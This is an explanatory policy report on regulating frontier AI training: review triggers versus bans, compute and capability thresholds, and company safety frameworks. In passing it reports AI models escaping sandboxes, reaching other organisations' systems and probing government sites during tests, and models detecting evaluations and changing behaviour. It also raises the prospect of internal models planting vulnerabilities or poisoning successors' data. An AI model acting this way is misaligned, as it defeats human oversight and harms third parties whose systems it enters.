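# Review Triggers and Prohibitions for Training Highly Capable AI

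## How frontier models are trained and where rules can intervene

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A training run is the computation that produces a model or substantially changes it. Since 2023, governments, companies and campaign groups have argued about what should happen when a training run exceeds a set amount of computation, or when tests show that the resulting model has a specified capability.

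Most proposals use one of two kinds of rule. A review trigger requires a developer that crosses a specified line to undergo review, after which the reviewer may allow, restrict or refuse the activity. A prohibition forbids the activity beyond that line, permanently or until stated conditions hold, and a developer cannot get individual permission with evidence about its own project. In practice, a review requirement amounts to a ban if the regulator refuses every applicant, and a ban with generous exemptions works like a licensing system.

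### The stages of development

Developers first collect, clean and filter huge amounts of text, images and other data. In the next stage, pretraining, the model makes predictions about the data, and each time it errs, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet a usable product.

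The earliest practical point for a rule to intervene is just before pretraining. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that pretraining runs are long, expensive and planned well ahead, so a government can ask for the plans, or forbid the run, before anything dangerous exists. However, the reviewer has no model to test at that stage and must rely on forecasts. Belfield also envisages evaluations at intervals during the run, which would give the reviewer a partly trained model to examine.

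Post-training makes the base model usable. Developers train it further on chosen examples, or apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, says these steps use far less compute than pretraining but can still make a model more capable. A rule that covers only the pretraining run can therefore miss the step at which a dangerous skill appears. A law could instead require a new review after every substantial modification, or ban particular kinds of post-training, such as training a model to break into computers. A pause can also be limited to this stage. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning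 for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, while it hardened its research environments; its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

Several of the incidents of 2026 happened during testing. To learn whether a model can attack a computer network, the developer has to let it try, ideally inside a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the outside world. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI's summer slowdown followed the escape of an unreleased model from its sandbox. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which one of its Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems during a cybersecurity evaluation (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). So a rule might need to govern the tests as well as their results, by requiring approval of the containment beforehand or by forbidding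 some tests outside secure facilities.

The next stage is internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model inside the company, often before any public release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from external deployment partly because staff often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. The model may also be able to change the company's code or launch training runs, which no outside customer's chatbot can do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had by then said that AI wrote roughly 90% of the company's internal code. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that a compromised or misaligned model in that position could distort safety research, plant vulnerabilities in code or poison its successors' training data.

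Many rules do not cover a company's internal use of a model before release. Kwon and Casper attribute this gap to product law, where duties begin when a product enters the market. One US federal bill of 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, had no enforcement mechanism for systems that a company did not release. A law could close the gap by requiring review before the first internal use, or by prohibiting a specific use, such as having the new model build its successor.

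Public release comes last, either through an interface the company controls or as downloadable weights. The company can shut off an interface but can't recall weights that others have copied. Release is the most familiar point at which to apply a rule, because the model is finished, the test results are in and the public is about to get access. But by then the company has already run any risks from theft, testing and internal use.

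In practice, these stages don't follow a strict order. Developers keep fine-tuning models after release, and internal systems in particular change continuously, without version numbers to which a law could attach a duty. Developers also use models to help train their successors, so one model's internal deployment is part of the next one's development.

### From notification to a permanent ban

Several intermediate rules are possible between no rule and a permanent ban, and they impose very different requirements on developers. For example, a hypothetical company, Corrin, plans to start a training run on 1 March that will use 100,000 chips for four months and perform about 4 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. This would be a frontier run under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office,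 the threshold is 10^26 operations, and the bill covers a company as soon as it has started such a run.

With no rule, Corrin starts training. The government learns of the model when Corrin announces it, which Belfield describes as normal until shortly before 2024.

Under a notification rule, Corrin writes to the government in February and starts on 1 March whatever the reply. This gives officials only time to prepare. A duty to notify is not by itself a review trigger, because it does not require anyone to examine the project.

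Under mandatory assessment, Corrin has to examine the training run before it begins. In Belfield's version, the company might submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. The safety case would cover the capabilities Corrin expects, its information security and its testing plans, and outside assessors could criticise it. Operators of nuclear power plants already file documents of this kind. If the law requires only an assessment, Corrin can still start on time after a damning one, though a court or newspaper may later see the record.

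Under a licensing rule, a regulator decides whether Corrin may start, and can attach conditions such as stronger security or a pause for tests halfway through. Belfield compares this with the approval that governments require for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. The effect of a licence depends heavily on which stage it covers. If Corrin needs one only for release, it can train freely from March and have a finished, possibly dangerous model on its premises by July, before the regulator has had a chance to refuse.

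Under a conditional pause, neither Corrin nor its competitors may start training until a stated condition holds, however good Corrin's safety case is, and Corrin cannot meet that condition alone. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's two sponsors in Congress, Sanders and Casar, the condition is that a new federal regulator be running, with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies can also pause themselves. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted training of its latest models in September 2026 and promised to resume only once it was confident of additional safeguards. OpenAI set that condition itself and decides when it has been met.

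A permanent ban ends the project if the model would fall into the forbidden class, and later rules do not reopen it. For Sanders and Casar, that class is superintelligence. The term broadly means AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual work, but their definition starts lower, at systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Corrin's managers would risk up to 20 years in prison.

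Real bills combine these approaches. The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause other advanced development, and require developers to get federal approval to deploy after the pause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The original FRONTIER Act relied on audits but also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Under that bill, Corrin could start without permission and be ordered to stop in May.

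### What is at stake in the choice

Frontier AI rules mostly address the same harms. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that every US state bill it examined covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that an AI commits with minimal human control. Most also cover loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system. The fear with biological weapons is that a model could coach a non-expert through work that used to require a specialist. A more speculative harm, not on that list, would be to the AI systems themselves if some of them turned out to have feelings. That would call for an ethics review rather than a safety review.

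People who agree on the harms still disagree about whether to review training projects or prohibit them, because they have different views of what a reviewer can know. Those who favour review are relying on reviewers to tell dangerous projects from safe ones in time. Supporters of prohibition think reviewers can't do this, or that one mistake would be so harmful that no realistic error rate is low enough.

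Relying on forecasts and tests has some merit. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* predicts that they will catch many capabilities before deployment, but it also describes why forecasting is difficult. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training reached around 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance jumped well above chance. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. That explanation is scientifically reasonable, but it is of limited help to a reviewer, who mostly needs to know whether an attack will work.

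Testing the finished model avoids the forecasting problem, but AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful. Purser evidently takes this as a reason to build up auditing, but a campaigner could cite it as a reason for a ban instead.

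How early a review must happen also depends on when the harm could occur. A review before release is early enough to stop customers from misusing a model, but too late if the model escapes during testing.

Under a ban, somebody still has to predict which training runs would produce the forbidden kind of model, and Corrin may not know. A ban can draw the line low enough to leave a margin for error, but it would then stop some runs that would have done no harm and might have helped with medicine or productivity. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends heavily on the odds of disaster. In the AP report, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, likened the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. At odds like those, even a very good examiner is not good enough. President Trump, who has called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax", mainly sees the drawbacks of slowing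 down. One can also consistently support review for next year's model and a ban on superintelligence.

### The debate from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause on the largest training runs, and OpenAI publicly advocated licences for powerful models. That October, President Biden ordered developers to report the largest runs, but President Trump revoked the order in 2025. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The laws that California and New York adopted in 2025 mainly require developers to disclose their precautions. CSIS concludes that the most demanding proposals failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law.

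Attitudes to regulating AI changed in 2026. In April Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities, and the White House briefly considered compulsory review before release, then settled in June for a voluntary scheme. Over the summer OpenAI's agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, and the heads of the leading companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump, while Sanders and Casar proposed their ban. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by 4 December there were three serious bills, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The SAFE AI Act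 would have government evaluators test models before internal use as well, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The same week Irreplaceable, a new group modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development.

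## Drawing the line by training compute

Many laws and bills on frontier AI use training compute to define which models they cover. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A compute threshold is a set number of these operations, such as 10^25.

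### How to estimate training compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a dense model, every parameter (roughly, every weight in the network) takes part in processing every token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter per token. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter, and this takes about four more. So the standard estimate is:

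training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose Corrin, the hypothetical company from the previous section, trains a smaller, dense model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 in several US laws and bills. Unlike dense models, many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the formula counts only the active parameters.

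Outsiders can reach a similar number from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of these chips for 90 to 100 days. At their rated speed, the chips would have performed about 6.4 × 10^25 operations in that time. Chips in a large cluster spend a lot of time waiting for data and typically run at a third to a half of their rated speed, so the true figure was probably between 2 and 3 × 10^25. A cloud provider could do this calculation from its own records without learning anything about the model's design.

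There is no standard way to measure training compute. Heim and Koessler think this matters little, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year when they wrote. At that rate, an error of 50% amounts to less than four months of growth.

### What the thresholds trigger

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attackers. Corrin would have to do all of this for its 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model, but crossing the threshold does not require it to get a licence before training.

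President Biden's 2023 order set its threshold at 10^26 operations. Companies training models above it had to tell the government about current and planned training, describe how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order is no longer in force, but California's SB 53, one of the disclosure laws of 2025, uses the same threshold, as does the FRONTIER Act. Corrin's model, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, would fall outside both. These rules all require disclosure or scrutiny, whereas the treaties that some campaigners propose would ban training above much lower caps.

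Some rules add a financial test. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed, initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the compute cost more than $100 million. Rules add these tests because chips keep getting cheaper, so a start-up may be able to afford an amount of compute that only a giant company could afford a few years earlier. Transformer quotes an estimate that Nvidia's H100 chip is about three times as good as the older A100. If H100s run at 40% of their rated speed and rent for $2 an hour, 10^25 operations cost roughly $15 million and 10^26 roughly $150 million.

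Revenue is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is, and mostly shows which developers can afford to comply. A revenue test would also miss a new laboratory that has billions from investors but no product yet, and so no revenue. A spending test would cover that laboratory, but lawmakers would have to decide whether to count costs such as failed runs and salaries.

### The case for compute

The main advantage of using compute is that a regulator can know before a training run begins which side of the line the project falls on, because the developer has already chosen the number of parameters and tokens. Capability evaluations and user counts are available only later.

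Training compute is also easy to measure, and the measurement leaves little to dispute. A developer can stay under the line by using less compute, but this normally produces a weaker model, which is partly the rule's purpose. Large runs are also hard to miss. In Transformer's article, Josh You, an analyst at the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips, compared with the around 500,000 that OpenAI had in total at the start of 2025.

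Compute thresholds also spare small developers expensive testing. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without a threshold, regulators would have to require costly tests for dangerous capabilities on every new model, including thousands that foreseeably pose no risk. Only the largest companies could afford that. The argument is good as long as the threshold stays close to the frontier, but much weaker if ordinary start-ups begin to cross it.

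Drawing the line by training compute makes sense only if compute is related to danger. The evidence that it is comes from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's training compute and its error in predicting text. Error falls smoothly as compute increases, but the relationship between prediction error and particular skills is much less regular.

### Whether compute can decide what is allowed

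Heim and Koessler argue that compute should serve only as an initial filter. They call it a crude proxy for what a model can do, and an even cruder one for large-scale harm, which also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Some large models will be harmless and some small ones dangerous. So a regulator should use the threshold to select models for notification, testing and risk assessment, and then base the precautions on the results.

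This seems to rule out a compute-based ban, since compute alone would determine whether a training run is prohibited. But Heim and Koessler make an exception for compute-based precautionary measures that a regulator can remove if they turn out to be unnecessary. A temporary ban on training runs above 10^27 operations, for example, might qualify.

It is hard to find out whether a ban on training is unnecessary. Tests on a finished model can show that extra security around it is excessive, but a training ban leaves no model to test, so the evidence has to come from smaller models or from general progress in safety research. A ban that fits the exception would therefore have to state in advance what evidence would be enough to lift it.

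The argument also assumes that better measures are available in time. Heim and Koessler want the final decision to rest on capability evaluations because these track the actual risk more closely. That won't persuade someone who expects a model to deceive its evaluators or escape during training. Heim and Koessler reject evaluations as an initial filter because they come too late, and the same problem applies to a ban on training. Their argument is strong against a permanent ban at a fixed number, which would keep forbidding models long after people could tell they were harmless, but much weaker against a temporary ban.

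### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations, for example with better network designs or better use of data. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that better algorithms contribute as much as a doubling of compute every nine months, or a factor of 2.5 a year. More recent estimates are higher. Aigazine, reporting on Epoch AI data, gives central estimates of 3 to 8 times a year from one 2025 paper and about 10 times a year from another, with wide margins of error.

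The table shows how much compute it would take to match a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today.

| Efficiency gain per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 8 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^23 |

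At the slowest of these rates, the compute needed to match today's 10^26 FLOP model falls below the EU's line in about two and a half years, and at the fastest, in one year. These rates are for general performance, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or more slowly.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers compete to train the same small language model as fast as possible on fixed hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the training time has fallen from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold speedup over 82 improvements. That is roughly a fivefold speedup each year. But some of it comes from keeping the chips busier, which saves time without reducing the number of operations. Tricks that work on a tiny model also may not work on a huge one.

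Anthropic has provided the best evidence that this is already a problem for the law. On 4 December 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a Chinese news report. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much. Companies normally keep these figures secret, so a legislature that chose 10^26 in 2025 had little way of knowing how soon that threshold would be out of date.

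### The fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is the error that scaling laws describe. To measure it, a developer gives the model text that was not in its training data and records the probability it assigned to each actual next token. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a loss of 0.91 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 40% on (geometric) average, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

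In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate, but takes one year at the new rate.

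These seemingly small differences in loss accompanied large changes in what the models could do. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki puts GPT-4 at a loss of about 0.91 and says that groundbreaking mathematical results began with a model at about 0.76. Nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and in smaller part to AI automating the work.

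The size of the break is uncertain. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi doubts that the break is an artefact of the measurement, but notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects it is, that the sample of code is small, and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens partway through. Broader indexes of capability don't show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has hypothesised that this mismatch could arise because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens.

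Loss can fall because of more compute or better algorithms, but a compute threshold measures only the compute. Pachocki therefore proposes that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. That would solve much of the efficiency problem, because a model trained with a better method would have a lower loss however few operations its training took. But companies would need a shared test. Microsoft could report a comparable figure, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, only because OpenAI had given it access to the same code sample and the two companies split text in the same way.

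### Gains that come after pretraining

Loss has a blind spot of its own. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks:

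| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 was more capable.

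A compute threshold has the same weakness if it counts only pretraining, as Heim and Koessler recommended. They estimated that improvements after pretraining could raise a model's capability as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They still wanted to leave them out because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the operations, and because developers fine-tune the same model many times, often after someone else has built it. Leaving out 1% was sensible, but the exclusion is harder to defend now that developers rely so heavily on reinforcement learning. Under a recital in the EU's act, the total instead includes the compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Even a complete count can be misleading if an operation used for reinforcement learning adds more capability than one used for pretraining.

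Reasoning at the time of use adds capability that training compute doesn't measure. Models such as o1 write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and users can pay for more steps, so the same trained model can be harmless with a little reasoning and dangerous with more. Epoch AI found that capabilities started to improve faster around the time such models appeared. It found no acceleration on one of the four measures it examined, a test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools.

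Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, can also make a model more capable than its training compute suggests. Suppose Corrin uses its 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model to write millions of worked solutions, and a second company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens that include them. By the formula, the second company uses 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold, but its model may still gain much of the large model's capability. Under the EU's recital, the compute used to generate the solutions would count, but the recital does not mention the compute used to train the large model.

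### Governor Newsom's objection

Newsom raised a version of this problem when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He wrote that smaller, specialised models could prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so, and that a law based on size could give the public a false sense of security. He questioned whether regulation should be based on cost and computation at all, rather than on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors."

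Transformer's article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that somebody has to decide which models to evaluate. Alternatives such as the number of users track capability less well than compute does, and regulators can often measure them only after release. The article also argued that new dangers would probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, so it made sense to test those first. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that scrutinising the largest models gives society some time to prepare before smaller developers catch up. Heim and Koessler expect other regulations to deal with some specialised models.

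These replies count against abandoning thresholds, but they don't show that Newsom was wrong about small models. Transformer's claim that the best language models had always been the ones with the most compute was true in October 2024 but did not stay true for long. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Versions of SB 1047 allowed for this by also covering any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold. Transformer called that clause "a bit of a fudge", and it has a practical drawback, because a developer may not know that the law applies to a model until after building and testing it.

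Newsom has since become more willing to regulate by compute. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes 2026 recommendations from Newsom's administration that would let the state cap the computing power a company uses to have AI do AI research. The cap would limit that activity rather than the size of a single training run. The recommendations are not yet law.

### Moving the line

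A fixed threshold is easy to plan around, but it goes out of date in two ways. As chips get cheaper, more developers cross it with models far from the frontier. As algorithms improve, models trained with less compute than the threshold can have dangerous capabilities. Raising the threshold fixes the first problem but makes the second worse, and lowering it does the reverse.

The case for a rising threshold is strongest when the worry is capabilities no model has yet. Transformer suggested setting the line just above the current generation, testing the next one, and raising the line if the tests found nothing dangerous. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, has objected to lower lines on similar grounds. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him saying a draft bill with a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs "will eventually sweep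 in most of Silicon Valley". In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he puts the leading models at roughly 10^27, a hundred times higher.

A falling threshold makes more sense once people know a capability is dangerous and want to track it as it gets cheaper. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, having earlier supported 10^26 as a starting point. McCandlish's disclosure weakens Sacks's case, since a line anywhere near 10^27 would have left out most of that year's Claude models. But Sacks has a point about cost. If 10^25 operations cost around $15 million, plenty of start-ups can afford them, so a threshold that low probably needs a revenue or spending test alongside it.

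A relative threshold would rise automatically as training runs grew. For example, a law could cover every run that uses at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date, which would always include the biggest projects. However, the regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, and Corrin might not know whether it was covered until its competitors had reported theirs. As the threshold rose, runs that could still produce dangerous capabilities would also fall below it. If the law banned anyone from exceeding the largest run to date, that run would stay the largest, and the threshold would become fixed.

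Another option is to use effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by how much more efficient algorithms have become since a reference year. If efficiency tripled every year, a run of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 2029 would count as 10^26 in 2026 terms. Heim and Koessler regard effective compute as a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure. A regulator would need to know about training methods that companies guard closely.

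Whichever method a legislature picks, the threshold will sometimes be wrong, and the damage depends on the kind of rule. If a review trigger is set too low, the developer of a harmless model loses time and money, and reviewers have less attention for the projects that matter, but the model eventually goes ahead. If a ban is set too low, the model is never built, and the developer has no way to show that it would have been harmless.

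If the threshold is too high, a review trigger misses some dangerous models and a ban leaves them legal. A ban also gives developers a strong reason to get more out of the compute below the line, through better algorithms and more reinforcement learning. Kaplan raises a similar worry about limits on pretraining loss. A review trigger creates a weaker version of this incentive, since a developer with a promising large project can still apply to go ahead.

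Review also gives regulators the information they need to correct the line. If a regulator examines twenty models above 10^26 and finds nothing worrying, it has grounds to raise the line. Under a ban at 10^26, there would be no such models to examine. Tests of models just below the line could still show that it is too high, but the regulator would have difficulty learning that it is too low.

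## Drawing the line by what a model can do

Training compute gives only a rough idea of what a model can do, so it works best as a first filter. A capability threshold is defined by a specific ability, and tests show whether a model has it. For example, a rule might apply once a model can guide an amateur through making a known biological weapon.

### From a harm to a passing mark

To set a capability threshold, a developer or regulator names a harm, names an ability that would enable it, builds a test for that ability, chooses a passing mark and attaches a consequence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which documents the safety testing of a model OpenAI released that September, gives an example from biology. The harm is a novice creating a known biological threat. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices are held back mainly by a lack of laboratory skill, especially the practical knowledge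 that scientists pick up at the bench and rarely write down. So it looks for the ability to work out why an experiment failed.

OpenAI uses four tests to decide whether a model needs safeguards against people who want to use it for biological attacks. For one of them, scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used, then wrote 156 questions in which somebody makes a realistic mistake and gets a bad result. The model has to find the mistake and fix it. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI set the passing mark at their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%. It passed three of the four tests if its refusals to answer count as correct. OpenAI therefore rated the model "High", which requires the company to maintain those safeguards.

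The weakest part of this chain is the link between the test and the harm. Answering written questions is very different from helping an amateur grow a virus, and OpenAI accepts that studies in real laboratories may change its conclusion. Choosing a pass mark also involves guesswork. OpenAI has a higher biology rating, "Critical", for models that could, for example, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. In one of the tests for this rating, the model has to predict how mutations change the function of a human protein. OpenAI set a provisional pass mark of 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that the choice was difficult. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40, but nobody has established that danger begins at 0.60.

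### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold sets a limit on the harm itself, combining its probability and size. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

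In principle, a regulator could derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. To use invented numbers, suppose a government will tolerate at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a major biological attack. Suppose also that 50 people seriously attempt one each year, and that each has a one in a million chance of success without AI. The yearly risk is then about 50 × 10^-6, or 1 in 20,000. A model that doubled each attacker's chances would raise the risk to the government's limit, so the regulator would set the capability threshold at doubling, and the developer would design its tests to detect that.

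However, if there are really 500 attackers, the risk is about 1 in 2,000 before any model is involved, which is already far above the government's limit. Estimates of this kind could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Aviation regulators can work from long records of flights and failures, but no such record exists for frontier AI. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They also warn that a strict limit on estimated risk would give companies a reason to produce low estimates.

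Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body, reports that capability thresholds are the most common kind in company policies, because they relate more closely to harm than compute does and are easier to measure than risk. But they don't account for the circumstances in which people use a model. A model has the same capabilities whether ten vetted researchers can use it or anyone can download it, but the risk is very different. The brief also describes an alternative in which a company lists intolerable outcomes and assesses whether a model could uniquely enable a scenario that leads to one of them. Meta took this approach in its 2025 framework.

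### What companies promise to do at the line

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. They could choose their own thresholds. The resulting policies, usually called safety frameworks, differ most in what happens when a model crosses a threshold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, rates models in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the current wording for a Critical rating in cybersecurity. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity and turn them into working exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's makers, and an exploit is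 a way of using a flaw to break in. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. The framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model, both during development and before release. OpenAI reviews these safeguards itself and may go ahead once it judges them good enough, so the Critical rating is a review trigger.

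According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the protections each required, and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new one as a set of more flexible responses. A board member contrasted the new approach with tying the company "to the mast".

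Anthropic gave several reasons. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, reports that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. The company also argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. In a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

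Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is mostly about disclosure. It has main sections on a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and on "Risk Reports", including external review of the reports. An appendix sets out "Commitments Related to Competitors", and the old safety levels now appear only in an appendix of notes.

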